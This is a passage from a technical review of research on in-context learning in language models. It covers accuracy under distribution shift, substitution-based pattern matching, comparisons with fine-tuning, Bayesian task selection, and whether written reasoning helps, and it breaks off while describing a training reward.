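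De Wynter also gave GPT-4o demonstrations that all had the same label. With a task description, its average accuracy was 63%, the same as with a normal mix of labels, so it was evidently not just copying the label. With demonstrations alone, its average was 48%, also about the same as with a normal mix. But always repeating the demonstrated label would score about 50%, so the second result is very weak evidence of what the model had learned.

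### How much accuracy falls with distance

De Wynter fitted a straight line to accuracy across the five test sets. The slope was negative for every ordinary kind of prompt. It averaged −0.4 for demonstrations alone, −0.5 for prompts with a description, and −1.4 for chain of thought.

The paper gives no unit for these slopes, but they are almost certainly in percentage points per step from one test set to the next. Five scores that fall by $b$ points at each step have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,b$. GPT-4o's slope with chain of thought was −2.7, which would give a standard deviation of 3.8 points, close to the reported 4. If the slope were per unit of $\delta$, the standard deviation would be only about 0.8.

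Over the four steps from the nearest test set to the farthest, accuracy falls by about 1.6 points with demonstrations alone and 5.6 points with chain of thought. The largest fall for any model is GPT-4o's 11 points. The slopes vary a lot, and the spread of the chain-of-thought slope (±1.9) is larger than the slope itself.

De Wynter calls in-context learning "brittle" under distribution shift. That is fair for GPT-4o with chain of thought, but too strong for a loss of less than two points. The wording also varies between versions. De Wynter calls in-context learning "an effective learning paradigm, but limited" in the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, and "relatively weak" in the paper's conclusion.

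A small slope isn't good evidence of robustness either. The averages include prompts with too few demonstrations and tasks that the models could hardly do. With demonstrations alone, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 28% and no model averaged above 50%, so accuracy couldn't fall far. Accuracy fell less with distance when the labels were random, but it also started near the guessing rate and could hardly drop further. The smaller fall is therefore weak evidence for de Wynter's view that models normally focus too much on accidental features of the demonstrations.

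Unfinished answers may partly explain the larger decline with chain of thought. De Wynter limited these answers to 1,024 tokens. The demonstrated steps for the substring task use roughly twenty tokens to describe each character, so an answer in this style would reach the limit after about fifty characters. The average string was already longer than that at a distance of 0.45. De Wynter counted unreadable answers as wrong, and when a separate analysis excluded them, the sensitivity of chain of thought became hard to see.

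The study's figures are a poor guide to current systems. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the study excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Correct demonstrations of another kind

More recent evidence comes from changing the demonstrations instead of the test inputs. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 sentiment-classification demonstrations and an instruction naming the task. They then edited some of the sentences to reverse their meaning and changed the labels to match, so every demonstration was still correct. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", and its label changed from "positive" to "negative".

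When Qiu and colleagues edited all 32 demonstrations, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.9% in Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing demonstrations with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" caused only a mild drop, so the larger drops weren't simply a failure to identify the task.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edited demonstrations lead a model to process the test input as if its meaning were reversed too. A model that copies labels from similar demonstrations could make the same errors. The edited sentences are worded much like the originals, and a positive test sentence may resemble "I can't say that this film is wonderful" more than it resembles an openly hostile review. A model whose representation gives too little weight to "can't" would then copy the label "negative". The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

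The largest of the much newer Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected, though the smaller versions still lost accuracy. Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in logic puzzles when they added irrelevant facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises. On the hardest puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. At least for these changes, the problem seems to have largely disappeared in better models.

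*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) reports that models with a better general ability to learn in context are more accurate, but that a large enough shift lowers accuracy even in those that learn well. The choice among correct demonstrations can also matter for large models. On a task linking people to companies, Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters did better when each person in the demonstrations was clearly connected to one company than when the connection was ambiguous.

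### Swapping interchangeable fragments

Distance between distributions does little to predict which particular inputs a model should get wrong. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching in a way that does predict this. Under its definition, a learner treats two fragments of input as interchangeable once it has seen that they always led to the same output when the rest of the input was the same.

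More precisely, let $f$ be the correct mapping and $D$ the observed inputs, all of the same length. Choose some positions $I$ in the input, but not all of them. Two fragments $a$ and $a'$ are functionally $k$-equivalent at $I$ if

1. $D$ contains at least $k$ pairs of inputs that have $a$ and $a'$ at those positions and are identical everywhere else, and
2. $f$ gives the same output for both inputs in every such pair.

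In the substitution graph, every possible input is a node, and a line joins two inputs if they differ only by equivalent fragments. The coverage of the data is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from an observed input by following these lines. Substitution gives the learner no basis for answering inputs outside the coverage.

The demonstrations of daxes and feps make a small graph:

```
purple diamond (fep) ——— purple circle (fep)

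green diamond (dax)  ——— green circle (?)
```

Exchanging "diamond" and "circle" after "purple" doesn't change the label, so the two words are equivalent with $k = 1$. This equivalence also joins the green diamond to the green circle by a line, which gives the green circle the label "dax". No line joins the top row to the bottom row, because the purple diamond and the green diamond have different labels.

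This complicates the distinction between matching and rule inference. Dasgupta and colleagues treat a shift towards "dax" after the line "purple diamond → fep" as a sign of rule inference, but that line makes the two shapes interchangeable in the graph. A learner that only swaps fragments would therefore make the same shift without representing any rule about colour. An input made of new words, such as "emerald rhombus", separates the two better. It has no connections in this graph, so a learner would need something other than substitution to label it. Requiring more evidence also shrinks the coverage, since with $k = 2$ the green circle falls outside until a second colour has appeared with both shapes and the same label.

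Chang and colleagues tested the account on small transformers that they trained from scratch, so it concerns learning in the weights. Each input had three tokens, and two randomly chosen functions determined the output:

$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2),\, x_3)$$

Two pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ are interchangeable if $f_1$ gives the same intermediate value for both. Because the functions were random, the models had no other regularity to exploit. With 50 possible tokens, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at the guessing rate of about 1 in 50, however long training continued. Within the coverage, accuracy improved faster for inputs supported by more shared contexts. The models also learned to represent interchangeable pairs with similar internal vectors, which resembles how larger models represent inputs of the same class.

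Making the models bigger did not reduce the amount of data they needed. For a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, Chang and colleagues proved that a learner restricted to substitution needs about $n^c$ examples to handle all new combinations of familiar parts, where

$$c = 2.5 - \frac{0.5}{k}$$

The amount of data required grows as a power of vocabulary size, with a measured exponent of 2.26, so doubling the vocabulary requires nearly five times as much data. The exponent was about the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

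Substitution works badly when one token affects the answer in two ways. If $x_2$ also feeds directly into the second function, two token pairs that produce the same intermediate value are interchangeable only if they share $x_2$. Even when the training data included most of the possible combinations, a model needed 36,000 passes through that data to reach 96% accuracy.

This account applies to prompts only by analogy. A language model has learned from its training data that emerald is a kind of green, so it may well be able to handle "emerald rhombus". A graph for in-context learning would have to include the training data as well as the prompt, and nobody can compute such a graph for a large model. This could be one reason a test input's distance from the demonstrations predicts accuracy so poorly.

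Chang and colleagues also describe ways to generalise beyond the coverage. A learner might discover that the order of two inputs never matters, or reuse one operation at several steps. It could use the second approach for parity by going through the string and flipping its answer at every zero. Such a learner should be equally accurate on 00001111 and 01011010, so varying the inputs while keeping their length constant is a useful test for it.

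### Comparisons with fine-tuning

Poor performance on unfamiliar inputs could be a weakness of in-context learning or of language models in general. To find out which, researchers compare putting examples in a model's prompt with using the same examples for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested this with artificial languages. A grammar expands abstract symbols step by step until only digits remain. For example, one symbol can become "31" or "123". The models saw strings from the language without any instruction. The researchers checked whether a model gave new correct strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct string scores better than a randomly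 chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The experiments covered 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model had an AUC above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average AUC ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning was also better in most models when both methods used the same number of strings, though in-context learning came close in three models with about 7 billion parameters.

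In-context learning was more sensitive than fine-tuning to the choice of symbols. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same but replaced the digits with letters or with tokens that rarely occur in training data. Qwen-2.5-7B's in-context learning was worst with the rare tokens, while fine-tuning was affected much less. A learner that had learned the abstract grammar would perform equally well with any symbols, so in-context learning seems to depend partly on how well the model already represents the tokens.

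Ghosh and colleagues tested the two methods on languages the models hadn't seen, which they made by changing between one and five rules of the grammar. The methods did about equally well, and both worked well only on the language nearest the original. Unlike in the parity task, the rules themselves change here, and the model isn't given any sign of this. A model that had learned the original grammar perfectly should therefore reject many of the new strings. The result shows how far the two methods tolerate changes to a grammar, but it is weaker evidence of whether either has learned a rule that holds for unusual inputs.

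In-context learning does much better when the test requires known facts in a new form. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, written with the name first. The model had to give the name when shown the description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it was nearly perfect. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, because it always chose names that had been answers during training.

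*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) also found in-context learning strongest on this dataset, and giving the fine-tuned model up to 16 attempts didn't help.

In-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts used invented words. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested the reverse, "glon are less dangerous than femp". In-context learning was much better than fine-tuning on syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements. In a larger network of 110 invented categories, it helped with reversals and syllogisms but made very little difference for categories with only one fact in the data.

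These results are compatible with those from artificial languages. When "glon" appears in a question, the model can use attention to find the earlier sentence about it, whichever word came first, and it has already learned in training that "less" reverses "more". But it has to learn the structure of an invented grammar entirely from the examples. In-context learning may therefore generalise well mainly when the model has already learned in training how to transform the facts given in the prompt. The weaker results with nonsense words fit this too, though Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model.

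They also combined the two methods by having a model write out what followed from the data in its prompt, then fine-tuning on both the data and those inferences. This matched or beat in-context learning in many of their tests. Fine-tuning was therefore limited partly by which statements the training data spelled out.

Training can affect how much a model depends on similar demonstrations. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studied four open models that were trained further on translation, database queries and converting sentences into formal representations, with labelled examples in their prompts. When those examples were always similar to the target, the models became less accurate on inputs without close neighbours and copied labels more often. When the examples were random, the models gained little from a similar example in the prompt. Training on a mix of similar and dissimilar examples made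 the models accurate whether or not the prompt contained examples close to the input.

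## Tasks the model did not meet in training

An unusual test input may still belong to a familiar task. If the mapping from input to output is new, however, the model can infer it only from the demonstrations, and the best-known theory of task selection implies that the model will fail.

### Choosing among known tasks

In Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, each demonstration shifts the model's confidence among a stock of tasks from training. For a task $c$ and demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, the probability of the task is

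$$p(c \mid \text{demonstrations}) = \frac{p(c)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, c')}$$

if the inputs are equally likely under every task. The prior $p(c)$ reflects how common the task was in training. To answer, the model averages the predictions of all its tasks, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose the stock of tasks contains only doubling and squaring, and squaring was four times as common in training. Because training text contains mistakes, the correct answer under each task has a probability of 0.9, and ten other numbers have a probability of 0.01 each. The demonstrations are 2 → 4, 3 → 6 and 5 → 10.

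| Demonstration | Probability under doubling | Probability under squaring | Odds of doubling to squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | – | 1 : 4 |
| 2 → 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 : 4 |
| 3 → 6 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 22.5 : 1 |
| 5 → 10 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 2,025 : 1 |

For the test input 7, the model answers 14 with a probability of almost 0.9, although no demonstration contained a 7. It handles new inputs well as long as the task is one it learned in training.

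Suppose the task is now to add two, and the demonstrations are 2 → 4, 3 → 5 and 5 → 7. The first fits both known tasks, and the other two each have a probability of 0.01 under either, so the odds stay at 1 : 4. For the input 7, the model gives 49 a probability of about 72%, 14 about 19%, and the right answer, 9, just 1%. More demonstrations of this kind would not help, because a task with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero.

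The outcome also depends on how much probability the model assigns to errors of different sizes. The squared errors on the three demonstrations add up to 10 for doubling and 340 for squaring. If small errors are more likely than large ones, for example normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the odds become $e^{(340-10)/50}/4 \approx 184$ to 1 in favour of doubling. The model's predictions then centre on 14 because, of the tasks it has, doubling comes closest to fitting the demonstrations.

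A Stanford AI Lab blog post that sets out the account includes a result that is awkward for it. GPT-3 learned almost perfectly a made-up task in which sports were labelled "animal", vegetables were labelled "sport", and so on. The post suggests that a concept could combine parts, such as familiar categories and the familiar operation of permuting labels. A model could then select a combination that never occurred in training. This would explain the result, but it also makes the stock of concepts far larger than a list of training tasks and makes it much less clear which failures the account predicts.

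### The training function with the lowest error

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction on GPT-2 models they had trained from scratch, so they knew which tasks the models had seen in training. They trained the models on numbers instead of text. Each prompt paired up to 100 inputs, each a list of 20 numbers, with the outputs of a randomly drawn function. The functions came from one of three families: linear ($w^\top x$), quadratic (the same, with every entry of $x$ squared), or a small two-layer neural network.

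Each model reached almost zero error on new functions from its own family. On another family, its error approached that of a function from its *training* family fitted to the examples in the prompt by gradient descent. For example, a transformer trained on linear functions in effect fitted the best linear function to quadratic data. The models trained on linear and quadratic functions also showed a spike in error when the number of examples equalled the number of input dimensions (20), as linear regression does.

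Wang and colleagues then trained a model on all three families and tested it on four others: square-root functions, cubic functions, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and a network with a different activation function. Each time, its error was close to that of whichever single-family model did best. They call this a low-test-error preference, though their theorem is about error on the demonstrations. For two training tasks $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with weights $\pi$ before the prompt and $\tilde\pi$ after it,

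$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,\exp(\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w)$$

With enough demonstrations, $\Psi_\mu$ favours the task whose training inputs were more like those in the prompt. Under mild conditions, $\Psi_w$ is at least zero if $\alpha$ has the lower squared error on the demonstrations. This comparison of errors is essentially the one that favoured doubling over squaring. The proof covers only mixtures of linear tasks, so the evidence for the other families is experimental.

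Training on more tasks from the same family did not help models with other families. Models trained on 1,000,000 linear functions did as badly on quadratic functions and on networks as models trained on 1,000. But the experiment covered only three families, far fewer than appear in a language model's web training data, so it doesn't show how often a language model would have no suitable training task to draw on.

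Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is directly relevant to invented labels like "dax". A model had to compute a linear function, round the result to a class, and give that class's label from the prompt. Models trained on a wider range of labels did better with labels they had never seen. But when a quadratic function determined the classes, the wider range made no difference, even though the prompt contained the right label. An invented label therefore tests whether a model can attach a new name to a class it can already compute.

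They also gave Llama-3-8B a classification task that its training is very unlikely to have contained. Each input was a word, and a random linear function of 30 of the 4,096 numbers in the word's input vector determined which of ten classes it belonged to. Even with about 1,000 demonstrations, accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. The model did far better when it could copy the answers from a repeated list.

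A GPT-2 model trained on a smaller version of this task learned it, so the task is not impossible for a transformer. But the classes are unrelated to the words' meanings, and Gao and Gao found that the label lookup also fails for classes a model doesn't represent, such as parity. Llama may therefore have lacked the features it needed. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether it can infer a new rule from features it has.

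### Learning beyond the training tasks

Whether a Bayesian learner can handle a new task depends on how wide its prior is. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compare two ideal predictors for a sequence $s$:

$$M(s) = \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{seen tasks}} p(w \mid s)\, f_w(s), \qquad G(s) = \int_{\text{all tasks in the family}} p(w \mid s)\, f_w(s)\, dw$$

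The memorising predictor $M$ uses only the tasks from training, while the generalising predictor $G$ uses the whole family that those tasks came from. In one setting, the model predicts the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. Suppose there are two colours, the training urns were 10% or 50% red, and three of the first four balls are red. $M$ can never give red a probability above 50%. $G$ adds one to the count of each colour, and so gives red a probability of $(3+1)/(4+2) \approx 67\%$.

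Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like $M$, and those trained on many behaved like $G$. Those trained on an intermediate number first resembled $G$ and moved towards $M$ as training went on. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the same order, a general solution followed by a specialised one, in a simplified model of documents with topics. So whether the same architecture is confined to its training tasks depends on how many there were and how long it trained.

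$G$ is still a Bayesian predictor, and its new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) went further in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* by leaving part of the task family out of training. Each task was a linear function of ten numbers, defined by a weight vector of length one, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere. They trained models only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole and tested them on tasks near the opposite pole.

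When the training region extended to about 120° or more, the transformers solved tasks everywhere on the sphere about equally well. With noise in the outputs, the threshold rose to about 135°. A Bayesian predictor with the correct prior for the training region cannot do this, because its estimate never leaves the region and can at best be the nearest task inside it. The transformers did better than this predictor on new tasks because they had fitted the training distribution imperfectly. With wide regions, they performed similarly to least squares, which works for any linear function.

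In ten dimensions, however, a region of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, so the training data left out very little. The threshold was about the same in three dimensions, which is more impressive because the region covers only 75% of the sphere there. Models also generalised to some extent from regions of only 45°, which cover less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer, in which training on varied tasks makes the error negligible on a task that had no chance of appearing in training.

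These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. All the tasks on the sphere are linear, so a model that has learned one procedure for solving them can handle weight vectors it hasn't seen. But it would still fit a linear function to quadratic data. Goddard and colleagues cite studies in which transformers failed when the kind of function changed.

A single model can both select known tasks and learn new ones. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on three common tasks and a varying number of rare ones. Models trained on enough rare tasks could also handle tasks outside the training set. Removing the directions in the residual stream that encode the common tasks eliminated at least 84% of the benefit of context on those tasks, but at most about 13% on new ones. Removing a second,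 nearly perpendicular set of directions eliminated 85–100% of the benefit on new tasks and at most 4% on common ones.

Yan and colleagues also studied 12 pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took familiar tasks, such as translating a word into French, and changed the input word or the answer in an unnatural way. In nearly all the models, the internal vectors for the altered tasks lay mostly outside the directions for the familiar ones. Yan and colleagues did not intervene on these vectors, so we don't know whether the models use them to learn the altered tasks.

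Training can also force a model to rely on its prompt. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on arithmetic problems in which each symbol stood for a different element in every sequence, so the weights could not store what any symbol meant. The models were almost perfectly accurate, even on new algebraic structures. The researchers isolated three mechanisms. One is an attention head that copies the answer to $a \cdot b$ when the prompt has already given $b \cdot a$. Another recognises the element that leaves others unchanged, and the third rules out answers that don't belong to the structure. Copying can therefore be one step in a procedure that works for new tasks.

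### Arbitrary symbols in pretrained models

These transformers were all trained on the kind of problem used to test them. Ordinary language models were not, but *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gave an early sign that they could still follow unfamiliar patterns. In one simple example, the model has to swap the first two of three digits and drop the third, so "5 3 0" becomes "3 5". The paper also uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of small grids demonstrate a transformation.

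OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved 85 of 800 ARC puzzles when the grids were written as digits. Some of the puzzles may have been in its training data, so Mirchandani and colleagues replaced the digits with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The model still solved 44 on average. Its accuracy on newly generated sequences that combined operations such as reversing, shifting and repeating was 75% with the usual symbols and 58% with random ones.

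Memorised answers can't explain the scores with random tokens. But the operations are common in text and code, so the model may have selected known operations and applied them to new symbols. The drop from 85 puzzles to 44 could mean that it had memorised some of the puzzles, or that it handles unusual tokens less well.

### Between recall and a general procedure

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, examined this dependence on particular tokens more closely. They tested ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including checkpoints from throughout training, and several Llama 3 models. Four of their six tasks use randomly chosen tokens, so the prompts almost certainly never occurred in the training data. A model that succeeds must be applying some procedure rather than recalling a text. The other two tasks, which need stored knowledge, are translating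 words and naming a country's capital after the prompt has swapped the capitals of two countries.

The table shows accuracy in per cent over 1,000 prompts for each version of the random-token tasks.

| Task | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated sequence of ten tokens | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| The same, with ten different random tokens inserted each time | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Pick the first of four words | 77.8 | 87.8 |
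| Pick the second | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Pick the third | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Pick the fourth | 90.1 | 99.1 |
| Label a sequence by which of two words it contains | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| The same, with ten distracting words | 66.9 | 71.8 |

Literal copying was almost perfect in every model with at least 410 million parameters. A general procedure for finding the $n$th word should work equally well for every $n$, but Pythia-12B picked the second word less often than random choice among the four would have.

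Copying was also less accurate with rare tokens. The researchers could not easily count tokens in the training data, so they used each token's number in the tokenizer's vocabulary to estimate rarity. Tokenizers add common character sequences first, so a high number usually means a rare token. In Pythia-12B, the correlation between token number and copying accuracy was −0.76. The gap between common and rare tokens shrank early in training, then levelled off after about 20,000 of 143,000 steps. It was similar across model sizes.

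Niu and colleagues therefore argue that in-context learning is more than recall of the training data, but not a symbolic algorithm that works the same way whatever the symbols are. They dispute Olsson and colleagues' description of induction heads as completing a pattern regardless of which tokens it contains.

The effect of rare tokens counts against that description, but it could arise before any copying. If training has barely adjusted the vectors of two rare tokens, the vectors may be hard to tell apart, and even a fully general copying circuit would then confuse the tokens. Niu and colleagues also argue that further scaling is unlikely to remove the differences between easy and hard versions of a task. Their own Llama results cast some doubt on this, because inserting random tokens lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 6 points, compared with 29 for the larger Pythia-12B.

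Random tokens make the text new, but the model may still have met the task in training. Web pages contain many repeated passages and labelled lists, from which it could have learned every one of these procedures. The study separates recall of a text from use of a procedure, but does not settle whether a model can learn a procedure from the prompt.

### Models that never trained on language

A model that has never seen language can't have learned a task from language data. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA. The models had to infer a rule that turns one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit. Each of the 100 rules consisted of one or two basic operations. In every trial, two random DNA letters stood for 0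 and 1, and the test string was not among the demonstrations.

Evo2's accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, as it did for Qwen3 language models on the same rules written in digits. With one demonstration, Evo2 did much worse than always guessing the most common output, so it depended on the examples. It was best at copying and local changes, while Qwen3 was better at rules that depend on a single bit or a summary of the whole string.

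Evo2 was trained on DNA, so it can't have learned the format of questions and answers from human text. It may still have learned some of the operations the tasks require, since DNA contains many repeated and altered stretches. Its strength in copying and local changes would fit this.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, controlled all of the training data. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of artificial sequences, each generated by a new random program, so it never saw the same "language" twice. They then gave it Wikipedia text in six languages and measured how many bits it needed to encode each byte. After a million bytes of context, roughly two novels in English, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, compared with eight for a model that has learned nothing.

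It also learned to compare numbers. After 8,192 examples, it picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was twice the other, and 68% of the time when they were close. It did no better than guessing on the binary digits of π, which look random.

The training data contained no human language, so the model must have learned the patterns of English or Hindi from the prompt. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich nevertheless describe the model as Bayesian. Their random programs include noise, which gives every possible sequence some probability, so the prior excludes no language. They also chose the training settings by how well the model transferred to natural language, so some information about language influenced the design. The test measures prediction of running text, which is in-context learning only in the broader sense.

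This result makes the Bayesian account harder to test. The account clearly predicts that a model with a stock of two tasks will fail on a third, but if the prior covers every sequence, it predicts only that some tasks need more examples than others. The useful question is then how many demonstrations a language model needs for a given mapping, and that number depends on how much probability training gave to similar mappings.

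### What undisclosed training data leave open

Nobody outside the company can check what a commercial model was trained on. The developers of the GPT and Llama models, for example, have not released their training data. Even in an open dataset, it is much easier to find a particular string than a task that appeared in another form.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests models on rules from invented languages, including one derived from English in which word order depends on parity. The study searches eight common training datasets for key phrases from its prompts and answers, and measures how soon the expected answers stop matching word sequences in existing text. For a rule made up of about 17 instructions, the search found a match for a paraphrase of one. This is good evidence that the models did not memorise the answers, but they may have learned the individual instructions separately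 and combined them. The search also covered only public datasets, not the companies' own.

Invented labels and random symbols don't guarantee that a task is new, since the model may already know how to classify the inputs or reverse a list. Researchers can also draw a function at random after training ends. That exact function is new, but the model may have trained on many others from the same family.

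A new task can be learned from examples only if it has some regularity that the learner already favours. Suppose an experimenter drew the output for each of the 256 possible eight-bit strings independently at random. Training could not have supplied this mapping, but demonstrations of 100 strings would give no information about the other 156, and no learner could do better than chance on them. In a language model, the preference for some regularities over others comes largely from training, so making a task less familiar does not remove the influence of training.

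## Whether working out the rule first helps

Before answering, a model can write down the rule that connects the demonstrations' inputs and outputs, then apply it to the test input. A correct rule should work even if the test input doesn't resemble any of the demonstrations. But if the rule is wrong, the model may perform the wrong task, whereas in the Bayesian account it averages over several possible tasks.

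The following example is adapted from Navigate, a task in the BIG-Bench collection of reasoning tests. The question is whether a walker who follows the directions ends up back at the start.

```
north 2, south 2 → yes
east 3, west 3 → yes
north 1, south 1, east 2, west 2 → yes
north 4, south 2, east 3, west 1 →
```

The third demonstration is the closest match because it has the same four directions in the same order. A model that reuses that demonstration's label answers "yes". If the model first writes out the rule "opposite directions must cancel out", it calculates that the walker is 4 − 2 = 2 steps north and 3 − 1 = 2 steps east of the start, and answers "no".

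*Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made the matching error in this example but avoided it after training to state rules. However, the demonstrations don't determine the rule, because all three are labelled "yes" and "always answer yes" fits them equally well. The model can only get the right rule from the question about returning to the start, which it could interpret without demonstrations. The example therefore shows a model carefully performing a task it could already do, rather than inferring a new one.

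### Written reasoning compared with direct answers

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested whether written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) helps when the demonstrations follow an explicit rule. They gave 16 models 8,594 problems from nine datasets, with 2 to 14 demonstrations each. The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Both conditions used the same demonstrations, which contained no worked steps. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

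| Dataset | Task | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transform a grid of symbols | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| MiniARC | Transform a small grid | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| 1D-ARC | Transform a single row | 41.3 | 34.9 |
| RAVEN | Complete a row of symbols | 17.3 | 7.4 |
| List Function | Transform a list of numbers | 44.6 | 38.8 |
| SCAN | Turn commands into actions | 62.8 | 60.0 |
| MiniSCAN | Translate between invented languages | 20.9 | 17.2 |
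| COGS | Turn sentences into logical forms | 19.7 | 14.9 |
| SALT | Translate English into an artificial language | 37.7 | 34.2 |

Direct answers were better on every dataset, by 5.1 points on average. Two more elaborate ways of prompting for reasoning trailed direct answers by 8.0 and 9.6 points. On the two datasets where Zheng and colleagues could vary the number of demonstrations, the gap widened as they added more. Reasoning did help some models on particular datasets. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gained 3.4 points on List Function, and GPT-4o-mini gained 6.4 on SCAN. The overall result fits de Wynter's finding that chain-of-thought prompts lost more accuracy than prompts with demonstrations alone as the test inputs became less familiar.

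Zheng and colleagues give two main reasons why reasoning before answering lowers accuracy. One is that the reasoning puts a lot of text between the demonstrations and the answer. To test this, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy usually fell as the filler got longer. When they moved a model's own reasoning before the demonstrations, accuracy improved but stayed below that of direct answers. On MiniARC and COGS, filler lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, even when the filler was longer. So distance can't be the whole explanation, and something in the reasoning itself must also lower accuracy.

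The other reason is that the models often wrote down the wrong rule. On List Function and MiniSCAN, Zheng and colleagues tested separately whether models could find the rule and whether they could apply the correct rule when given it. The models were consistently better at applying rules than at finding them. On MiniSCAN, they succeeded at both on only 5.3% of the problems but got 16.7% right with chain of thought, so many of the correct answers evidently didn't come from a correct written rule. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model that writes out its reasoning also relies on the unwritten process that produces direct answers.

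One of their examples shows this clearly. The task is to return everything after the first 0 in a list:

```
81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 → 41, 0, 89
43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22 → 22
20, 89, 0, 53, 73 → 53, 73
18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93 →
```

Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered "53, 40, 93". But the Python function it wrote as the rule compares neighbouring numbers, and returns "89, 21, 53, 40" for the same list. The function also fails on all three demonstrations, so running it on them would have exposed the mistake. The prompt allowed only one attempt, and the model could not run code.

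The test of the rules on List Function was rather strict, because Zheng and colleagues ran each function on all the data available for the task. A function could fit the three demonstrations and still count as wrong, which makes the models look somewhat worse at finding rules than they were. But functions like Llama's contradict the demonstrations, so they would have failed even a test on the demonstrations alone.

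Zheng and colleagues also tried three early reasoning models on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, averaged 26.5% when answering directly, using less than a tenth as many tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest score on MiniARC but did badly on the other two. These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how much current models gain from reasoning.

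### Training a model to write better rules

If bad rules are the problem, training might fix them. Wang and colleagues' method, CoDI, uses two copies of the same model. The first copy receives three demonstrations but not the test input, so it can't tailor its rule to that input. It writes a strategy consisting of a general rule, three to six steps for applying it, and a note on when it applies. The second copy receives only this strategy and the test input, and answers. It can match the test input to a demonstration only if the strategy repeats one.

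There are no correct strategies to learn from, so the training signal is how well the second copy answers. Let $a$ be its accuracy with a given strategy, $b$ a running average of its accuracy on the same task, and $c$ a measure of its confidence between 0 and 1. Leaving aside a lower limit on the denominator, the reward is

$$g = \frac{a-b}{b^{\alpha}(1-b)^{1-\alpha}}, \qquad R = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\ln(1+10\,|g|)\,(1+0.5\,c)$$

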